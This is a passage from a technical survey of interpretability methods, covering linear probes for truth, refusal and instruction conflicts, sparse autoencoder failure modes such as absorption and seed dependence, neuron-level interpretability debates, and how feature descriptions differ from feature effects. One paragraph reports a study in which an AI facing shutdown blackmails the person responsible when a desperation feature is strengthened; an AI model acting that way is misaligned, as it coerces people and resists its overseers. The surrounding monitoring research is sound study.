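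The harmfulness and refusal labels may each merge further states. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, while the refusal direction is more uniform. *harmfulness directions in olmo* also finds that types of harm share a region of the space but not a single direction. *Minionese* describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions able to control refusal. Filling the empty cells separates the two properties a researcher has thought of, but any third property that varies with one of them stays mixed in.

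### Truth and negation

A probe for truth can fail in the same way when its training data contain no negated statements. In early work, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", and Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that it failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure with two directions. They approximate the internal state at the end of a statement as

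h ≈ m + τg + τps

Here m is the average state for the topic, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction g points from false to true for both kinds of statement. The polarity-sensitive direction s also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated.

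The product τp has a plain meaning. It is +1 whenever the statement would be true with "not" taken out, so for statements about cities it records whether the city and the country match:

| Statement | True? | City and country match? | State, measured from m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | g + s |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no | −g − s |
| Paris is not in Australia | yes | no | g − s |
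| Paris is not in France | no | yes | −g + s |

Affirmative statements fill only the first two rows, where truth and matching always agree. A probe trained on them learns the direction g + s. The same calculation as before gives a true negated statement the score |g|² − |s|². If g is longer, the probe also works on negations. If g and s are equally long, it cannot separate true negations from false ones, and if s is longer, it labels true negations false and false ones true.

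To estimate g and s separately, Bürger and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares to affirmative and negated statements on several topics. They then tested each direction on a topic left out of the fitting. The general direction classified both kinds of statement well. The polarity-sensitive direction did well on affirmative statements but got nearly all the negated ones wrong.

Much of the improvement comes from adding negations to the training data rather than from using two directions. With negations in its training data, ordinary logistic regression, which fits a single direction, reached 94.5 per cent accuracy on unseen topics, against 93.9 per cent for the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on g. Their classifier did modestly better on statements joined by "and" or "or" (75 against 70 per cent), and its advantage was larger on lies told in role-play. After the researchers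 removed both g and s from the states for city statements, a new probe could still separate true statements from false ones, so some other property must vary with truth within that topic.

Whether an affirmative-only probe fails depends on the network. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. They set a low bar for success, counting any result better than chance. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and on all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. They conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures lie in the models rather than the probes. But they tested only one layer of each model.

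The choice of layer matters a great deal. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair the wrong way round. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on other affirmative statements about cities. On negations, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, while those from the middle layers classified them well.

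The relative strength of the two directions matches this pattern. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. The general direction dominated in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a stage in the network's processing, not a universal property of truth representations. Plausibly, early layers represent whether Paris goes with France, and later ones combine this with the word "not".

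*Social Priors* (2026) applied Bürger and colleagues' method to a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The general direction perfectly separated true from false among both affirmative and negated statements. On 200 other statements, tested in 15 models, its median AUROC was 0.96. At a 1 per cent false-positive rate, however, it typically detected only half of the positive cases.

Even a direction that handles negation does not cover everything the word "true" covers. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on simple facts pointed in directions almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without the question. Probes also had difficulty with counting. One trained on claims about how many of two cities lie in a given country scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. These results come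 from models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers did not relate the directions to the models' written output.

A two-class probe also places truth and falsehood at opposite ends of one line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "true" and "false" in 16 models and found that they are not exact opposites. A probe can rely on the word "not" if every negation uses it. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) makes this harder by varying the wording, with negations such as "Water contains no hydrogen atoms".

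### Accurate probes that point in different directions

A probe's accuracy does not determine which direction its label refers to, even when the probe predicts the right property. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which the developer's instructions (the system prompt) conflict with the user's. For example, the system prompt might demand an answer in JSON, a data format, while the user asks for plain English. The researchers wrote 41 such conflicts and varied the wording and which side made which demand. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10 per cent of these trials.

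They then trained probes to predict, from the state at the last token before the reply, which side the model would follow. They fitted the probes in three ways, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two outcomes:

| Method | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difference between the class averages | 0.81 |
| The same difference, corrected for variation within the classes | 0.97 |
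| Logistic regression | 0.92 |
| Baseline using only facts about the prompt | 0.80 |

The researchers' metadata-only baseline had no access to internal states. It used the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side made which demand. It scored 0.80, so the best probe improved on surface information by 17 percentage points, compared with 47 over chance. The difference between class averages barely improved on the baseline. When the researchers shuffled the outcomes among the prompts, accuracy fell to chance.

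The true advantage over surface information may be smaller still. The baseline adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so it can't represent a preference that depends on a combination of facts. For example, if a model always prefers English to Spanish and plain text to JSON, no matter who asks, then which side wins depends on the combination of the type of conflict and which side makes each demand. A baseline that allowed for such combinations could score higher than 0.80.

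The three methods found quite different directions. The average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.02 between the plain and the corrected difference, 0.07 between the plain difference and logistic regression, and 0.30 between the corrected difference and logistic regression. Two random directions in this 4,096-dimensional space would have a similarity of about 0.01.

Suppose, for example, that a state has only two numbers. The first is c + n, where c is +1 or −1 depending on the class and n is heavy random noise. The second is n/10, which by itself carries no information about the class. The class averages differ only in the first number, so a probe built from their difference has weights (1, 0) and makes many mistakes. A probe with weights (1, −10) cancels the noise and recovers c exactly, yet the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. This perfect probe puts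 most of its weight on the second number, which has the same average in both classes, so steering along its direction would mainly change that number.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similar gap between prediction and steering in Llama-3.1-8B. On four of the conflicts, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2 per cent of coherent replies. The corrected difference separated the outcomes best at the layer they steered, but adding it raised the rate only to 15.6 per cent. They then fitted a logistic regression to each conflict separately, averaged the four directions and added the average, which raised the rate to 53 per cent. None of the four directions alone did nearly as well at the strength where the researchers compared them. The average may work because it keeps what the conflicts have in common, though two of the eight combinations of conflict and side did not respond to it.

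The label "follows the system prompt" may also merge different states for different kinds of conflict. The researchers repeated the probing in Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B and found similar accuracy overall. But when they trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, average accuracy was 0.50 in Qwen, which is chance, and 0.56 in GPT-OSS. The steering experiments used one model and four conflicts about format and wording, so their results may not apply to conflicts about safety.

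### Control tasks

An accurate probe may also have just memorised which words go with which label. To correct for this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. For parts of speech, the control task gave each word type an arbitrary tag.

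A linear probe on states from ELMo, an early language model, predicted real part-of-speech labels with 97.2 per cent accuracy and random labels with 71.2 per cent, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3 per cent on the real labels but also 92.8 per cent on the random ones. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Accuracy and selectivity can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0 points).

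Control tasks measure how easily a probe memorises random labels, so they can't show which of two real properties it uses. A probe that confused harmfulness with refusal could still be highly selective, because neither is a random label. Bao and colleagues' test on a network with random weights has the same limit. Their truth probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on that network, compared with 1.0 on the trained one. The difference shows that the probes detect something produced by training, which may or may not be truth.

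### The encoding probe

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compare correlated properties by reversing the usual direction of prediction. An ordinary probe predicts a property from internal states. Their encoding probe predicts the internal states from a list of properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They then remove one property from the list, refit the probe, and measure how much more of the variation in the states it fails to explain:

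contribution of a property = error without it − error with all properties

The encoding probe puts all the properties on a common scale, which accuracy can't do. In wav2vec2, a model that processes speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. Yet removing speaker identity from the encoding probe had less effect than removing either the phonetic or the acoustic properties. The contrast was sharper in a version trained to recognise speakers. An ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds from its upper layers better than chance, but phonetic properties contributed almost nothing to explaining the states there.

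Many words occur almost exclusively as one part of speech, so a probe for parts of speech may only be detecting which word is present. Shen and colleagues used the encoding probe to compare grammar and vocabulary in wav2vec2 and in BERT, a text model, and found that vocabulary contributed more in both. Removing grammar still increased the error when vocabulary was kept in the list, so word identity does not account for everything that probes for grammar detect. However, they represented each word by a fixed vector that ignores context, so some of what they attribute to grammar could be differences in meaning between uses of the same word.

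Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe cannot show whether the network uses a property. The results also depend on which properties the researchers include and how many numbers they use to represent each one, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in ranking the properties. Regression also cannot separate properties that always vary together. In the data on bombs and cakes, harmfulness and refusal have the same value in every example, so removing either one barely worsens the fit while the other remains. To separate them, the researcher would still need harmful requests that the model answers or harmless ones that it refuses.

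## How feature dictionaries divide states too coarsely or unevenly

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) determines which internal states activate each feature, but it doesn't reward features for matching how the network uses those states. The resulting dictionary can merge states that the network distinguishes, separate states that it treats alike, or contain features that seem to cover a category but miss some of its members.

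### What the training loss leaves out

For an internal state h and its reconstruction ĥ, training minimises the average of

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

As before, fᵢ is the activation of feature i and dᵢ is its write side, while λ sets how heavily the loss penalises activity. Some designs penalise the number of active features instead, and others, called TopK, fix that number in advance. None of these terms depends on what the network does after h. To make features match computational roles, the loss would need another term, such as one that compares the network's original output with its output when ĥ replaces h. Even that would test only the reconstruction as a whole, not whether all states that activate one feature are interchangeable.

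Suppose a property shifts the state by a distance x, at right angles to every direction already in the dictionary. Without a feature for the property, the reconstruction error is x². With a feature of length one and activation a, the loss is (x − a)² + λa, which is smaller than x² only if a is less than 2x − λ. A feature therefore helps only if x is greater than λ/2. If λ is 0.1, a property that shifts the state by 0.04 doesn't get its own feature, even if it determines whether the model refuses a request. A property that shifts the state by 3 can get one even if no later layer uses it.

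How often a property occurs also affects whether it gets a feature. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) considers properties that are either present or absent and all shift the state equally far. In that case, the best dictionary with N entries has one feature for each of the N most common properties. Rarer properties get no feature, however much they affect the output.

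### Merging and splitting

Each feature in a small dictionary has to cover many cases. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In a larger dictionary, three features took its place: one for letters, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites this as a standard example of feature splitting. Someone with only the smaller dictionary would label all three cases "base64" and miss any difference between how the network continues base64 that encodes text and how it continues base64 that encodes other data.

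A dictionary can also split features too finely. In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) give the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. If later layers respond to punctuation in general, the larger dictionary has no feature for the property they use. A researcher who ablates only the comma feature might see little effect and wrongly conclude that the network does not use punctuation.

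### Absorption

In the punctuation example, the general feature disappears. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature remains but fails to activate on some cases it should cover, where a more specific feature activates instead.

Suppose a text contains ten words that start with S, three of which are "short". Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The internal state is g for the seven other words and g + s for "short". Two dictionaries can rebuild all ten states exactly:

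| Dictionary | Active on the seven other words | Active on "short" | Total penalty, before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features, writing g and s | S feature | S feature and "short" feature | 7 × 1 + 3 × 2 = 13 |
| Absorbed, writing g and g + s | S feature | "short" feature only | 7 × 1 + 3 × 1.41 ≈ 11.2 |

The vector g + s has length √2, or about 1.41, while g and s have a combined length of 2, so writing g + s once incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than writing g and s separately. Training therefore tends to produce the absorbed dictionary. The read directions can easily produce this pattern. If the S feature reads along g − s, it scores 1 on the seven other words but (g − s)·(g + s) = 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The "short" feature reads along s.

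The label "starts with S" fits every passage that activates the S feature, because the feature activates only on words starting with S. But the feature is inactive on "short", so a researcher relying on the label would wrongly infer that "short" doesn't start with S. Ablating the S feature removes the general direction g from seven words and leaves it in three. The label "short" is incomplete because the feature it describes also writes g. Steering with that feature would push the network towards S words in general as well as towards "short".

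*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows the same pattern in an SAE trained on artificial data. One property was present in 5 per cent of the states and never occurred without a second, more general property. The feature for the general property did not activate when the specific property was present, and the specific feature added both directions to the reconstruction. The paper also proves that this pattern, called absorption, lowers the loss in this setting. The nesting matters because a feature that always added both directions would introduce an error whenever the specific property occurred without the general one.

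*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, measures absorption by finding the main feature for a concept and checking where it fails to activate. The score is the fraction of the concept's cases that the main feature misses but other features cover. In the example above, the S feature activates in 70 per cent of the cases and the score is 30 per cent, figures that *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) also uses to illustrate the measure. The gaps in real dictionaries can look arbitrary, and an earlier version of the test missed cases in which a feature was only partly absorbed or several features covered the case together.

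### Composition

The penalty also favours combining properties that don't imply each other. Leask and colleagues describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, needs two of them to rebuild a blue square, while a dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs one. If the directions for "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and have length one, the penalty falls from 2 to 1.41, as it did for "short".

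Composition can happen even when colour and shape are independent, as long as the dictionary has room for the combinations. It is more likely when properties often occur together, because a single feature for the pair can then replace two separate features more often. When this happens, the larger dictionary has no feature for "blue", only three features that each cover part of it. Labelling the blue-square feature "blue things" would be too broad for predicting when it activates, and would omit that steering with it also adds "square".

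### Dictionary size and random seeds

Researchers once hoped that a large enough dictionary would recover the network's own units. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If the reconstruction improved, the added feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered that information, and the reconstruction now counted it twice.

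Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers used the similarity of the features' decoder vectors as a guide. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were new. One responded to the phrase "make sure", which no feature in the smallest dictionary represented. Other features were variants of existing ones, and some resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as a feature for blue squares would resemble separate features for blue things and squares.

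The researchers then looked for parts inside the features of a larger dictionary. They trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", to rebuild the write-side vectors of the dictionary's 49,152 features instead of the network's internal states. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four for each feature. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

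This is good evidence that many features are made of smaller parts, but those parts are not basic units either. They explain only 55 per cent of the variance in the write sides. The four wrong answers in the test were random features, so parts that only indicated the right topic would often have been enough to pick the correct answer. A meta-SAE is also trained to reconstruct vectors sparsely, so it can split, absorb and combine in the same ways. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

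Even at a fixed size, the features an SAE learns depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open language model. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed for their initial weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two dictionaries to maximise average similarity, once by read side and once by write side. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared only 42 per cent of their features. With nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent.

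Unshared features had lower description scores on average than shared ones, but many are easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 for distinguishing text that activated the feature from text that did not. The feature matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A good description therefore does not show that a feature is a unit of the network, since another training run may divide the same states differently.

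The amount of disagreement depends on the dictionaries' design and training. Earlier studies of GPT-2 found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared, but they used smaller dictionaries and the activity penalty given above. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with that penalty than with TopK, and agreement rose with longer training. Agreement fell as the dictionaries grew, although one would expect it to rise if larger dictionaries converged on the network's own units.

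Some disagreement could arise because the network doesn't represent everything as separate directions. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points around a circle, and each feature learned to respond to one arc. A circle has no natural place to begin an arc, so SAEs trained with different seeds could divide it at different points equally well. Covering such shapes could also use up much of a dictionary. In one simulation, a dictionary with 100 million entries captured only 3 million properties, because most of its entries covered a single common property. But when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide the shape so finely. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries waste entries in this way.

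### Dictionaries tied to the model's behaviour

One response is to keep the features that most affect the model's predictions. Martin-Linares and Ling start from Matryoshka SAEs, which contain nested dictionaries. The first group of features must rebuild the state on its own, then together with the second group, and so on. A specific feature in a later group can't easily take over from a general one in the first, because the first group must rebuild the state without it.

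After training such an SAE, they score each feature in the smallest dictionary. At each token they calculate the gradient q, which gives the rate at which the next-token loss changes as the internal state moves in each direction. Feature i then scores

|fᵢ × (q·dᵢ)/|dᵢ||

The score is high when the feature is strongly active and writes in a direction that the model's prediction is sensitive to. The researchers take the 99th percentile of each feature's score over many tokens and keep the smallest set of features that accounts for 90 per cent of the total. They copy these features' read directions into a new SAE, freeze them, and train everything else from scratch. After seven rounds on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, 197 of about 65,000 features had survived both of the last two selections.

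New SAEs built around these 197 read directions did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several measures, particularly absorption and RAVEL, which tests whether one attribute of a thing can be changed without changing its others. When the researchers froze the same number of random directions instead, training drove their activity towards zero, so the benefit of the selected directions did not come from freezing alone. Scores for automated descriptions fell sharply in the dictionaries with the fewest active features. The main experiments exempted the 197 features from the limit on activity, which by itself weakens the incentive for absorption, but a version without the exemption showed similar trends.

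Each round still trains the SAE to reconstruct internal states, and the method uses the model's predictions only to select which features to keep. A feature that merges two important roles would score highly for both and be kept. The gradient also only approximates the effect of ablating a feature. Each new SAE relearns its write side, so a frozen feature may have a different effect in each round.

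### Features that disappear when words are combined

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) found that adding adjectives to a noun typically removed between 20 and 60 per cent of the noun's features, with greater losses as more adjectives were added. The study used 200 nouns with up to five adjectives each, and compared the features active at the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Labels for single features suggest instead that a state is a list of properties, so that a yellow shovel should activate all the features of a shovel plus some for yellow.

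Absorption, in which a feature for yellow shovels would replace the one for shovels, seems unlikely to explain this, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed broadly the same pattern. Accidental overlap between the directions for "yellow" and "shovel" also seemed too weak to account for losses of this size. In the middle layers, about 60 per cent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the network may have used some of them before the layer where they were missing.

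Bolik and colleagues count a feature as active however weak its activation, so some losses may be small changes around the threshold. An adjective also changes the network's internal state at the noun, so part of the loss may reflect a real change in how the network represents the object. Either way, a feature's absence at one layer is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent the property. The experiments covered models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but tested only one way of combining words.

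### The "already clean" hypothesis

Researchers usually explain neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts with superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs such concepts together in more or less arbitrary combinations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that much of this apparent mixing came from faults in the networks' architecture and from weak tools for studying them. On this view, researchers can study neurons directly. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped discover some of the original examples of such neurons.

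Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier that early researchers studied closely, were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of those neurons were now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also largely easy to interpret. In smaller versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds. Superposition would predict that neurons in smaller networks respond to mixtures of unrelated things.

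Cammarata also reinterprets a famous circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across neurons for dogs. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads that combination, although researchers had thought the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B suggest that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, when positive and negative activations count separately. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on the treatment of weak activations and on what counts as a single job, and Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

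In a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many small subnetworks, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, judged by which neurons drove them and which used their output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once.

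The hypothesis concerns why things come to share a neuron, so even if it is right, one neuron can cover states that need different labels. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This growth is understandable, but someone who labelled the neuron "iy" would still predict its activity badly.

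Critics question how far Goodfire's evidence extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. As models in the Gemma 3 family grew, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sorted tokens between experts. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated that check on the model Goodfire used, and counting neurons doesn't test whether each neuron has a single function. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt.

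Two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still took the older view in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describing neurons as contributing to several features depending on the context. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in multi-layer perceptron neurons, where it would create too much noise. The dictionaries that Leask and colleagues studied describe the residual stream, so on her view researchers would still need something like them even if every neuron had one clear function.

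## Descriptions that say when a feature is active but not what it does

Researchers need to know both when a feature is active and what it does to the network, but an automated description usually covers only the first. The model that writes the description is given texts that activate the feature, from which it can infer when the feature is active but not what effect it has. Two features can therefore have the same description but different effects, even when the dictionary lists them separately. Descriptions of neurons have the same problem, because what activates a neuron also differs from what the neuron adds to the network.

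### The read side and the write side

A feature's read side determines when it is active, and its write side dᵢ is the vector it adds when active. If a researcher replaced dᵢ with a random vector and changed nothing else, the same texts would activate the feature as strongly as before. The describing model would therefore receive the same passages and write the same description, even though the feature would have a different effect.

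An SAE is trained to reconstruct the state, so a feature tends to write in a direction similar to the one it reads, and a description of the texts that activate it is often a fair guess at its effect. But the effect also depends on which later layers respond to dᵢ, which the texts don't show.

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) describe two features for "green" in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose features read the state at one layer and write to later ones. Both features were most active on code that mentions the colour green, promoted words for green, and were active on the same token of the question "What is the color of grass?" Yet inhibiting one changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

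The two features connected to different later features. The one that mattered for grass connected to features for naming colours in various languages, including one that makes the model produce the word "green". The other connected mostly to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. Goel and colleagues therefore asked the model for the hex value of green. Inhibiting the second feature now changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

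The researchers found a similar split among features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. They used a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. The model normally refuses to take part. Several features had similar activating texts and promoted similar words, but only one made the model blackmail when strengthened. That feature connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Someone choosing a feature to monitor by its description could easily have picked one with no influence on the behaviour. The result comes from one scenario and a handful of features, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

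### Input features and output features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sorts features by role using two scores for each feature. Both start from the logit lens, which treats a vector as if it were the network's final state and converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. When applied to the vector a feature writes, the logit lens gives the tokens that the feature would promote if later layers had no effect, and the paper keeps the top 20.

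The input score uses ordinary text. Each passage that strongly activates the feature contributes the token where the feature is most active, and the score is the fraction of these tokens that are also among the top 20.

The output score uses an intervention. They give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and strengthen the feature heavily. Among the 20 tokens, they take the one that the model now ranks highest, with rank r and probability p, and calculate

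P = (1 − r/|V|) × p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the intervention minus P without it. The vocabulary is so large that the factor in brackets is close to 1 for any likely token, so the score is roughly the probability that the intervention gives to the feature's best token.

One feature in layer 8 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Its top tokens are all variants of "primary", and it is most active on that word. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect on the story the model was writing. Strong steering produced "school school school", apparently because the feature marks the current word as "primary" and later layers use that to predict what usually follows. A researcher who knew it as the "primary" feature would have expected steering to produce "primary" instead. By contrast, a "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input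 score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the reverse. Few features scored high on both. Features in the layers between scored low on both, but their activating texts may still have something in common, because the input score is low whenever the activating tokens differ from the promoted ones. For example, a feature that responds to questions about grass and promotes "green" would get an input score of zero.

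They then steered with each feature and counted how many of its 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average over all features was between 0.5 and 0.6. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while random selections of the same size barely changed it. Part of the gain is expected, because the output score and the token count both rise when a feature promotes the same 20 tokens. Selection also helped when the researchers considered only later layers, so the choice of later layers does not fully explain the gain.

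AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, offers a more independent check. These are its scores for steering at two layers of Gemma-2-9B, where higher is better:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
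| Difference between class averages | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Steering direction trained with labels (ReFT-r1) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that their selected features score two to three times as high as the original result. But selection raised the score of their own features by 86 per cent at layer 20 and by only 21 per cent at layer 31, so something else in their set-up accounts for much of the improvement. Selection also raises the average by discarding features, which does not help with a concept whose only feature has a low output score. A feature that changed the model's tone without favouring particular words would have a low output score even if it steered well.

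### Reading a feature's role from the weights

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) look for a feature's role without using any texts, by multiplying the feature's two sides by the network's weights. Two of their four calculations concern tokens, and the other two concern the next attention layer. Each position in an attention layer has a query and a key for each attention head, and it takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match its query.

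| Side of the feature | Multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Token embeddings | Input tokens that activate the feature |
| Write | Unembedding | Output tokens that the feature promotes |
| Write | Query weights of the next layer | How the feature changes what its position looks for |
| Write | Key weights of the next layer | How the feature changes which later positions attend to it |

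The network first converts tokens into vectors called embeddings, and the unembedding turns the last internal state into scores for the next token. The last two rows describe effects that no list of tokens would reveal. A feature could redirect the model's attention without being related to any particular word.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its tokens form a coherent group. The ten highest-scoring tokens must have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and the scores must be concentrated on a few tokens. They set the thresholds at the median for one reference layer and apply them to all the others, so the percentages depend partly on that choice. The pattern across layers stayed much the same when they varied it, and their labels agreed well with those of a language model that judged the token lists separately.

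In Gemma 2, about a quarter of features passed when Liu and Deng used the write side. The share was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The read side followed a similar pattern. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two sides differed. On the write side, almost no early features passed, but more than half did in the last layer. On the read side, the share started very high and became negligible after the first third of the network.

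They attribute the contrast to a difference in design. Gemma uses the same vectors to take tokens in and to predict them, and the read and write sides of its SAE features are closely aligned, so the two calculations give nearly the same answer. Llama uses separate vectors for input and output. An early Gemma feature, such as the one for "primary", can therefore appear to promote a word when it mainly recognises it. Arad and colleagues worked only with Gemma, and their input score compares activating tokens with promoted ones. In Llama, that score might be low even for early features that recognise a word well.

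To test the predictions about output, Liu and Deng ablated 100 semantic features in each of several layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used the prompt that most strongly activated each feature and measured how much the score of its top token changed. As a control, they ablated a non-semantic feature of matched norm that was active at the same layer and position. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for semantic features and between 0.02 and 0.13 for the controls.

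This is good evidence that the write side predicts a real effect on the output. Some effect was to be expected, because a vector stays in the residual stream unless later layers cancel it, so removing one that points towards a token should lower that token's score. The experiment used each feature's strongest prompt and measured a score rather than whether the model's answer changed. It doesn't test the read side, since ablation removes only what a feature writes.

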